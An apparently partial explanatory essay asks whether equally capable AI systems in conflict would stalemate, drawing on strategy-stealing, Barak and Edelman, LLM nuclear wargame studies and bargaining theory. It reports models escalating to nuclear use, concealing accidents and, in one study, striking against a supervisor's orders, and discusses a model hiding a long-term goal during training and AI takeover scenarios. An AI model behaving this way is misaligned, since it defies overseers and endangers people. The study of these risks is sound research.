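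In early 2025, in LessWrong comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, one participant estimated that about 50 biology experts could in principle build mirror bacteria, which are made from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, and that these would most likely kill most people. Another thought the bacteria would be too hard to make and that people could eventually counter them. The first still expected defence to be roughly as strong as attack at the limit of technology, but thought it might require everyone to live in sealed laboratories or exist as computer emulations. An aligned AI might then match its rival's military strength, but its users would have to make sacrifices that the rival would not.

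People also care about the present. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while the humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI then spends 1 unit for every 9.9 the humans spend, and gets about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time shift, which the majority might reverse by taxing savers. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time shift could lose much of the future's potential value.

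If the difference recurs every year, the loss continues. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI systems that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned system gives some resources to humans, while a misaligned one keeps them all. If any system with resources is insufficiently aligned, the human share falls to a baseline level or lower, so one well-aligned AI is not enough to protect it. For example, suppose both kinds could double their resources each year, but the aligned kind gives a tenth of its growth to people who consume it. A misaligned system that started with 1% of the AI systems' resources would hold half of them after about 90 years. People could avoid this loss by reinvesting what they received, but they would get no benefit from it in the meantime.

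According to the paper, aligned systems can remain dominant if misaligned ones expect penalties at least as large as the share that aligned ones give to humans. Christiano notes that in practice, a large majority could stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying its methods. The outcome then depends on enforcement, which requires the majority to detect the minority and act together.

### Rivals that want only to grow

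Carlsmith argues that some values could be at a disadvantage even if alignment were solved. A person who refuses to lie or exploit others cannot copy a strategy that depends on doing so. His main example is an agent he calls a locust, which wants to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. When it reaches a new galaxy, it might burn all the resources there to get to the next one 1% faster.

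Neither humans nor a paperclip maximiser would want to waste a galaxy in this way, so they could agree not to, but the locust would have no reason to join them. If burning resources gives the locust a decisive lead, its rivals can copy the strategy only by destroying what they hoped to use. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require limits on such agents, but he worries those limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

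One commenter on the talk thought conflict in space had perhaps an 80% chance of favouring defence. Because distances are so great, whoever reached a galaxy first could protect it with few resources, so leaving locusts unchecked might lose only about 20% of the future's value. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets. Carlsmith is less confident about the physics, but he admits that his argument lets him choose the most dangerous rival. Claiming that no possible set of values has an advantage over human values is much stronger than claiming that the values people are likely to compete against have none.

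### Barak and Edelman on long-range planning

In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman gave a different reason to doubt that AI would overpower people. They argued that people would have AI tools of their own, so the relevant contest would be between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and a company run entirely by AI.

They distinguish short-term work, which others can judge once it is finished, from long-term strategy, which nobody can judge with confidence until it has been carried out. Designing a bridge or writing software is short-term work, and leading a country is long-term. They expect AI to surpass humans at many kinds of short-term work, including hacking, but think its advantage will shrink as plans extend further into the future.

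The main reason given is that complex systems become unpredictable over time. An advanced weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple average does, but the two are about equally good for a day many months away. If the same is true of politics and business, extra intelligence helps less with long-range plans, and human leaders with good short-term AI could compete with a more intelligent AI planner.

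Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which engineers, lawyers and doctors scored higher than chief executives and politicians. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

Critics replied that selecting people for several abilities lowers their average on each one. Suppose success depends equally on intelligence and an unrelated trait such as charisma. The most successful 0.1% of people would then average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, compared with 3.4 if only intelligence mattered. Intelligence could therefore be as important as everything else combined even if many leaders were not exceptionally intelligent. Human scores are also weak evidence about abilities far beyond the human range.

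Another critic questioned the comparison with weather, since wealth and technology can keep growing while the weather varies within limits. The reply was that long-run outcomes have a predictable part, which simple rules capture well, and a chaotic part, which nobody can predict. This may be true of forecasting but is less convincing for planning, because a player can prepare for many possible futures by gaining money or allies, without predicting which one will occur.

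An AI with no advantage in long-range planning could also rely on short plans, such as breaking into computers and taking control of resources before its opponents' strategic judgement could matter. Barak and Edelman expect humans to use their own AI to build more secure systems, but this depends on defence keeping up with attack and on the tools being reliable.

Critics also doubted that AI systems with short-term goals would keep them. If a system learns to make its results look good in the short term, its developers may respond by judging it over longer periods. A system that already has a long-term goal may do well in training to stop its developers from changing that goal, so its good performance would not reveal the goal. The essay's reply was that this second possibility is plausible but speculative.

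### Defensive AI against hostile AI

Barak returned to the subject in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He works at OpenAI but presents the views as his own. He argues that an unaligned AI's ability to do damage depends on its power relative to others. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea could perhaps have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. He thinks humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, but that if there are many, the aligned ones could contain an unaligned one.

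He measures intelligence roughly in units of computing power, and people can use that intelligence to attack, to defend or for ordinary business. More capable AI makes both attackers and defenders more effective. As long as defenders have much more computing power than attackers, he expects them to keep the peace as police and armies do now. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to grow faster than its size. Keeping defenders ahead might require more spending on defence than today, but he doubts that any level of technology makes catastrophe inevitable.

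In the LessWrong discussion, Barak explained that aligned systems need to dominate the way the United States dominates North Korea, rather than have the rough nuclear parity that the United States has with Russia. His argument therefore does not support the idea that two equally capable AI systems would reach a stalemate.

One participant objected that defenders would have to succeed against every dangerous technology, perhaps within a few years. If they had a 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent threats, they would have about a 60% chance of stopping them all. Barak thought this implied that defence could be infinitely harder than attack. The participant replied that defence only had to be too hard for a civilisation to manage in time. People in 1825 could not have stopped an asteroid heading for Earth, although defending against asteroids is possible in principle.

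Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also argues that aligning AI with human wishes would not remove the danger. He thinks the main threat comes from the power that superintelligence would give people and from lower barriers to building dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes control. On this view, equally capable AI is not enough for defenders, because some of these technologies may favour attackers.

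Whether rivals ever become equal also depends on how quickly the leader improves and how soon it can turn its lead into control. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion expected the first superintelligence to win before a second existed to offset it. Another thought that even a six-month rise from the level of a brilliant human scientist to superintelligence could leave enough time to win a war.

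Several AI systems could also share the same flaw. One participant argued that AI systems might be much more alike than people, because the most powerful system could copy itself until it used most of the available computing power. If its developers had failed to align it, other systems might be misaligned for the same reason. KataGo's weakness survived training because KataGo played against copies of itself that had the same weakness. A defensive AI that shared its opponent's flaw could likewise be just as capable and still fail to protect people. Another participant thought developers could design training data to give their systems different values.

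*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes how rivalry between superintelligences might protect people even if no AI defends them. If the superintelligences control different territories and people can move between them, each has a reason to limit how much it takes, because people who leave stop producing for it. This works only if the AIs need what people produce. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* shows how competition between human groups could hurt them instead. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets no more than it would have without a deal.

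## AI models set against each other in open-ended simulations

A few researchers have put language models on opposite sides of a fictional crisis, where the moves range from recalling an ambassador to launching a nuclear strike. These experiments resemble a conflict between AI systems more closely than any board game does, but the models play far less accurately than chess engines.

### Simulated nuclear crises

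In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. One country had more warheads (1,944 to 347), and the other had more army divisions (140 to 16). Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and secretly chose its actual move, which could be different. The program revealed both sides' choices at the same time. There were 30 options, and the program gave each one a number. The models saw the descriptions but not the numbers, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war was 100, and a limited nuclear strike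 was 450.

The side that chose the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game outright, and otherwise the side ahead when time ran out won. Threats to destroy cities (850 or 950) counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. To simulate accidents, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing any nuclear option a model chose, even a warning, with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew that this was unintended.

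At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached the level of threats against cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only 27% of 285 conditional threats. Models never told their opponents when an action had been an accident.

The scoring partly explains this. A side that chose a milder move than its opponent normally lost ground, so restraint worked only if the other side was restrained too. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that Payne's study had not been peer-reviewed.

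### A deadline changed the winner

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, but six of these games ended in an outright win well before it. The table gives wins and losses, excluding games that models played against themselves.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
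| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude and GPT-5.2 each won three of their six games against each other, so an Elo rating based on those games would rate them as equally strong. But Claude won all three games that had no deadline, and GPT-5.2 won all three that had one.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually avoided escalating and lost ground. When it had a deadline, the average number of its moves rose from 78 to 200. In one 12-turn crisis, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

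If deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. The deadlines also came with different stories, as Payne acknowledges. In one, both leaders learned that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would destroy their regime. Either message could make a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

Luck also affected the outcomes. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and an accident could help the side that had it because higher moves gained territory. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents that escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2, in games it won against Gemini. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count these accidents as the model's own behaviour,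 although his text explains what happened.

Payne made one country the aggressor in every game, and it won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which is too close to half to show that the role helped. The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games overall, so an early lead was much less secure than a large advantage in engine chess.

### The same model on both sides

The three games between copies are the closest that Payne's experiment comes to a test of equal strength.

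| Game | First nuclear threat or use | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | turn 4 | 7 turns | outright win |
| Gemini against Gemini | turn 1 | 9 turns | outright win |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | turn 6 | 40 turns | one side ahead by 0.48 |

Only the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 resembled the drawn games of chess engines, although it still had a winner under the rules. Neither copy went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the final gap was less than a tenth of what an outright win required. Some games started with the aggressor 0.3 points behind, so this one may have changed very little in 40 turns.

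In the Claude game, by contrast, one copy was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat on turn 5. Two turns later, it threatened to destroy the other's cities, while the other made a milder threat against military forces. That difference turned a near-certain loss into an outright win. The players were identical, but they had to move at the same time, and the leading copy guessed wrong about its opponent's move.

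Each model played itself only once, each time in a different crisis. The Gemini game had a deadline and the other two did not, so the contrast may come from the crisis as much as from the model. The two copies also had different instructions, with one playing a cautious, image-conscious president and the other an unpredictable premier with a taste for dramatic gestures. Engine tournaments cancel out such differences with paired games, but in Payne's tournament a pair of models met in a variety of crises.

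In an earlier experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model run all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. They tested five models from three starting points, with ten runs of each combination.

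These simulations had no winners or losers, and each action added to an escalation score: −2 for reducing tension, 0 for keeping things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. The table gives the average score per country and turn.

| Model | Neutral start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
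| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

The choice of model mattered much more than the starting point, whereas the reverse was true for Claude and GPT-5.2 in Payne's games. Chance mattered too, since the score in some runs jumped by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2% of their actions, and the version of GPT-4 without safety training in about 7%. No model significantly reduced tension over the 14 turns, and all built up their armed forces. Eight equal players therefore tended towards an arms race, though the researchers had given some of the countries conflicting goals.

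The referee in these simulations was also a language model, GPT-3.5. It described the consequences of each turn, whichever model was playing, and the players read its summaries before choosing their next actions. Rivera and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 to save money and expected the choice to make little difference, but a referee that described events in more alarming terms could have pushed every country towards escalation.

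All five models are now old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and others found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models with better reasoning were no safer.

### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same result, but the crisis they simulated ended without war. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let the players set their own goals. When the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

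Responding to Payne's results, Panda and Reddie (2026) argued in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that models escalate because their training data contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the goals built into a game rather than from the models. They concede that a few runs of each version cannot decide between the two explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which could equally explain why their results differ from Payne's. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one crisis, varying only the goals and the type of move.

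Small changes in wording can matter as much as the goals. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against a country without nuclear weapons. The earlier rounds were the same every time, and a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. When the country was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. With the English prompt, the launch rate was 93% when the model was also told to do all its reasoning in English and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese.

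Four of the other models launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and situation. Two copies of Claude with slightly different instructions could therefore behave less alike than two models from different companies. Touchent tested single decisions, not games between models, but the result makes it harder to say when two AI players are equal. Identical chess engines differ only in the side they play and the randomness in their search, but identical language models may also have different instructions.

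Running the same simulation many times reduces the effect of chance but not of the model's biases. League and Dawson found one such bias in a set of Napoleonic wargames, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to its position. Two copies of a model would share such a bias, as two copies of KataGo shared a weakness to ring attacks.

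### How well the models play

General-purpose language models have made many mistakes in solved games. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested 11 of them at tic-tac-toe against programs that play it perfectly. A player who makes no mistakes always draws against such a program, but the best model drew 90% of its games and the worst 10%. None of the models drew a game of chess against a strong program. They also drew none at Connect Four, but this is weaker evidence of mistakes, because the first player wins that game with perfect play.

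Diplomacy, the alliance game described earlier, is closer to a real conflict, but the same benchmark found that only three of the models could finish even a minimal version of it. Duffy and colleagues got many models through full games with negotiation, with error rates of 6% to 14%, but each model faced six copies of a smaller one, so the games did not test equals. Training on the game itself helps a great deal. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied nuclear strikes, report that a language model trained specifically for Diplomacy outplayed Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. General-purpose models therefore probably fall well short of the best possible play in such games.

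The best-known public contests are on Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle, Google's data science site. OpenAI's o3 won its eight-model chess tournament in August 2025. The Spectator's *LLM chess* called the standard of play "woeful". According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each knockout match lasted at most four games. If one model beat each rival in 60% of games, with no draws, and one extra game decided tied matches, it would win a match about 68% of the time and all three rounds only about a third of the time.

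Kaggle also ran a separate ranking with more than 40 matches per pair, as Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports, which is a much better measure of strength. It later added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden identities, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then led every ranking, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. These rankings show which model is stronger, but not whether two equally strong models would usually draw, win about equally often or get results that depend on who moves first. To show that, the organisers would have to publish results by side and include games between copies of the same model.

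## How open-ended conflict differs from a board game

Even if such tests showed that equally strong models usually draw, they would cover only games with fixed rules. Top chess engines draw because they play one such game almost perfectly, start from a level position and can split the point without penalty. In a conflict between AI systems, any of these conditions can fail. When one does, the result may be harder to predict, or it may still be predictable but depend on something other than skill.

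### Distance from perfect play

How close an engine comes to perfect play depends on the size of its game, as in Jones's Hex experiments. Even KataGo, which is superhuman at Go, had hidden weaknesses. A military or economic campaign offers far more possibilities than a Go board, so a planner much better than any human could still miss most of the best plans.

Suppose Ann and Ben are equally good planners, and each has the same chance every month of finding a plan that would win the conflict. Whoever finds one needs six months to carry it out, and the other survives only by finding a way to stop it in that time, which is as hard as finding a winning plan.

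| Monthly chance of finding a plan or an answer | Chance that the other side finds no answer in six months |
|---|---|
| 5% | 74% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 2% |

Ann and Ben are equally likely to find a plan first, so luck decides who wins. Better planning leads to more stalemates here only if it speeds up discovery more than execution. If the planners could also carry out a plan in one month, a side with a 20% monthly chance of finding an answer would fail to find one in time 80% of the time. As chess engines approach perfect play, they should run out of winning ideas against each other. Nobody knows whether real conflict has a comparable limit, so its outcome is harder to predict.

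In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon notes that military analysts with the same information can reach different conclusions because the world is so complex. Two AI systems might disagree less often than two general staffs, but copies of one system could also make the same mistake.

### Players who can change the rules

Zermelo's theorem gives a value to a game with a fixed list of moves, and a new move can change that value. In Nim with two piles of one match each, the player about to move loses. Suppose it is Ann's turn and she discovers that she may pass once. She passes, Ben has to take a match, and she takes the last one and wins. If Ben can also pass once, he answers her pass with his own and she is back in the lost position, so the new move changes the result only while she alone has it.

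New weapons can work in the same way, and a new ally or factory is like an extra piece that arrives mid-game. Real conflict is arguably also a game with a value, though an enormous one, because the laws of physics allow only certain actions. But players could rely on that value only if they had already thought of every useful invention. Until then, the result depends on who invents what and how soon the other side copies it. Even players who knew every option would have to act simultaneously and hide their plans, so individual results could vary as they do in poker.

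### A head start that grows

Engine tournaments have opponents play each opening twice, swapping colours between games. Rivals in a real conflict may start building their forces at different times. Suppose Ann's and Ben's forces both double every six months and Ann starts six months earlier, so she always has twice as many units as Ben. If they fight under the square law with equally good weapons until Ben's force is destroyed, Ann keeps √(2² − 1²)/2, or about 87%, of hers. The table repeats this calculation for other head starts and adds the results under the linear law.

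| Ann's head start | Her units for each of Ben's | Force she has left, square law | Force she has left, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.12 | 45% | 11% |
| 3 months | 1.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 months | 2 | 87% | 50% |
| 12 months | 4 | 97% | 75% |

Ann and Ben are equally skilled commanders, but the result is easy to predict because it depends on who started first. Ann's lead also widens if she can use it to grow faster. If her forces double every five months and Ben's every six, the ratio of her forces to his doubles every 30 months.

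A lead might instead shrink, for several reasons. Growth usually slows as resources run short. Suppose each side has its own, equal limit and follows the standard S-shaped curve, which starts by doubling every six months and then levels off. When Ann reaches 90% of her limit, Ben is at 82% of his, and a battle would leave her with 42% of her force. When she reaches 99%, he is at 98%, and a battle would leave her with only 14%. But if both draw on the same limited supply, the shortage slows them in the same proportion, and she keeps her two-to-one lead.

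Ben may also be able to copy what Ann had to discover, much as AI coding tools have helped more teams build strong shogi programs. Other powers may join him against her. Having twice the resources may not make Ann twice as effective. Stockfish scored only 55% against a copy of itself with half the thinking time. That result is a better guide to planning than to fighting, where twice as many units can do twice the damage.

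### When fighting destroys part of the prize

Chess is zero-sum, but war destroys things, so both sides can end up worse off than if they had made a deal. Fearon illustrates this with two sides that have to divide $100. Either can choose war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, and both would prefer any split that gives each side at least $31.

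More generally, if Ann wins with probability p and war costs her a and her opponent b, as shares of the prize, both prefer a peaceful deal that gives Ann a share between p − a and p + b. The next table uses the same $20 costs.

| Ann's chance of winning a war | Least she would accept | Most that Ben would give her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $70 |
| 70% | $50 | $90 |
| 100% | $80 | $100 |

A peaceful deal exists in every row, even when Ann is certain to win. Equal strength affects the terms of the deal but isn't needed for one to exist. In Fearon's simplest version, one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. If both know everything relevant, Ann demands $70, the most Ben will accept, even though they are equally strong. If Ben made the demand instead, he would get the $70.

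Benson et al. (2016) note that in this version the odds of victory have no effect on the likelihood of war. They also find that, in reasonable cases, a move towards equal power makes war less likely, even when it leads the side making the offer to demand more.

### Why rational sides still fight

Fearon's puzzle is why wars happen at all if there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. One answer is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If fighting over $100 costs each side $20 and both are certain of victory, each will want at least $80, and no division can satisfy them. With these costs, a deal becomes impossible once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%. But rational sides could compare their information and settle on one estimate, so something must stop them from sharing it.

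Fearon argues that two sides may fight rather than settle because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100 and each has an even chance of winning it all in a war. War would cost Ann $20, but she doesn't know whether it would cost Ben $10 or $30. He would settle for $40 if his cost is $10, and for $20 if it is $30. If Ann demands $60, he accepts either way. If she demands $80, he accepts only if his cost is $30, and otherwise they fight and she expects $30. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that his cost is $30, demanding $80 gives her an expected 0.7 × $80 + 0.3 × $30 = $65, so she does that despite the 30% risk of war. Asking Ben his cost doesn't help, because he would say $10 in either case.

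Fearon gives the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about half if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about Russian forces in the region and how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to succeed.

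*War Is in the Error Term* argues that any conditions sufficient for war leave its outbreak partly to chance. In the example, Ann makes the same $80 demand whether or not war follows, and she cannot predict from what she knows which will happen. Superhuman intelligence might improve her estimates, but it would not remove Ben's reason to bluff.

Fearon's other main explanation is that a side may be unable to commit itself to keeping a deal. If whoever strikes first has a 75% chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth $55 to either side, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. A first-strike advantage leaves fewer deals that would hold, but Fearon doubts that it often causes wars on its own, since European leaders before 1914 believed in such an advantage and had still lived at peace for years.

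A war can also start because one side expects to gain a lead later. Suppose the prize pays $100 every year, both sides value next year's dollar at 90 cents, and a war costs Ben $200. Ann's chance of winning is 50% this year and will be 60% from next year on. All the payments together are worth $1,000 today, so if Ben fights now, he expects $500 − $200 = $300. If he waits, Ann can demand $80 a year from next year, because by then he would accept $20 a year rather than fight. Even if she lets him have the full $100 this year, waiting is worth only $280 to him, so he attacks. If her chance were going to rise only to 55%, he would wait.

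An even split every year would be worth $500 to each of them, but nothing stops Ann from demanding more once she is stronger. Fearon stresses that Ben attacks because he fears the peace terms he would later have to accept, not because he fears a later attack. A rising power can sometimes avoid such a war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength.

### Reading each other's programs

AI systems might be able to make commitments that states cannot, because others can inspect a program. The surprise-attack example shows what such commitments could change. The table lists Ann's average result and then Ben's, assuming peace would give an even split.

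| | Ben holds back | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann holds back** | $50, $50 | $5, $55 |
| **Ann attacks** | $55, $5 | $30, $30 |

Ann and Ben are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they both attack and get $30, although both would prefer $50.

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose Ann's program holds back if the two texts are identical and attacks otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, both hold back and each get $50. If he submits anything else, Ann's program attacks and he gets at most $30. Neither gains by changing programs, so they are in equilibrium even though they play only once.

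Tennenholtz also proves that an equilibrium of this kind can produce any payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others can't stop her from getting, which is $30 here. For example, if the shared program has Ann hold back while Ben attacks 40% of the time, Ann averages $32 and Ben $52. Ann has no reason to submit another program, because Ben's would then attack and leave her with $30 at most. Equal players who can read each other's programs can therefore reach many different results, and the theory doesn't determine which one.

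Comparing texts is also fragile, since one extra space makes two programs different. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses alternatives that look at what the other program does. One cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Another cooperates with a small probability, such as 10%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, they start a chain of simulations that lasts ten steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies that choice. With three players, if every program simulated both of the others, each simulation would start 1.8 new ones on average, so the calculation might never end.

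In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote short Python programs that could read their opponents' code, and the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code. A neural network with billions of parameters is much harder to inspect than a short script. Each side would also have to confirm that the program it read was the one its opponent would run.

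### Racing to commit

Binding commitments can also make conflict worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that AI systems could face the same incentive to commit before they have thought carefully.

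In its main example, two AI systems decide to punish unfair demands but have different ideas of fairness. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 units and Ben can use no more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 66⅔ for Ann and 33⅓ for Ben. If Ann commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Ben to the Nash solution, their demands total 116⅔ units, and neither can back down.

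One objection is that a superhuman system would foresee this, but the post argues that the pressure to commit comes early, when a system knows less than it will later. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the time pressure and suggests that both sides choose a demand before looking at the other's, then punish in proportion to the overlap. Two demands for 51% of a pie would leave each side with 47%, and two demands for 60% would leave each with only 20%. Its author later reported a possibly fatal flaw. A system might do better by giving in to an opponent who had committed without expecting it to give in, which would reward the stubbornness the scheme was meant to discourage.

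DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes how two AI systems could both lock in a demand for 60% before either had verified what the other had done. He studies changes to how both sides bargain that would leave both better off, whatever their original strategies. In one such change, the sides keep the same demands but agree to honour the outcome of a simulated war if talks fail. In Fearon's example, each would then expect $50 from failed talks instead of $30.

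The danger is that a side may demand more if it knows that failed bargaining would do it little harm, or that the two sides may insist on different substitutes for war. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* reports that sufficiently transparent agents each have their own reasons to avoid catastrophic failure. DiGiovanni notes that this result assumes both sides commit independently and can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. Whether real systems could do so is an open question.

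### What would count as a draw

A draw in chess ends the game harmlessly and gives each player half a point. A military stalemate also has no winner, but the two sides can keep losing people and equipment for as long as it lasts.

Under deterrence, neither side attacks because each expects to lose more than it would gain. This is more like a level position in an unfinished game than a draw, because deterrence can still break down. If the chance of a breakdown is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 39%. Deterrence also costs money. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, lists the costs of peace among the reasons why rational sides fight. In the example with a yearly prize of $100, an even split is worth $500 to each side, and fighting at even odds is worth $300. If each has to spend more than $20 a year on arms to keep the peace, and the winner of a war could stop spending,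 both would be better off fighting.

A negotiated split is the closest equivalent to a draw, since it ends the dispute and divides what was at stake. But equal sides may accept unequal shares, and a much weaker side may settle too, so a peaceful outcome is not evidence that the sides were equal. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is about average influence, so it is compatible with any of these outcomes.

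Peace can become more likely as stalemates become rarer. Fearon points out that some military technologies make both total victory and total defeat more likely. If states care most about survival, such technologies make war less attractive to both sides. Chess engines play more decisive games when the opening is closer to winning for one side, but two cautious rivals who expect a decisive result might never go to war.
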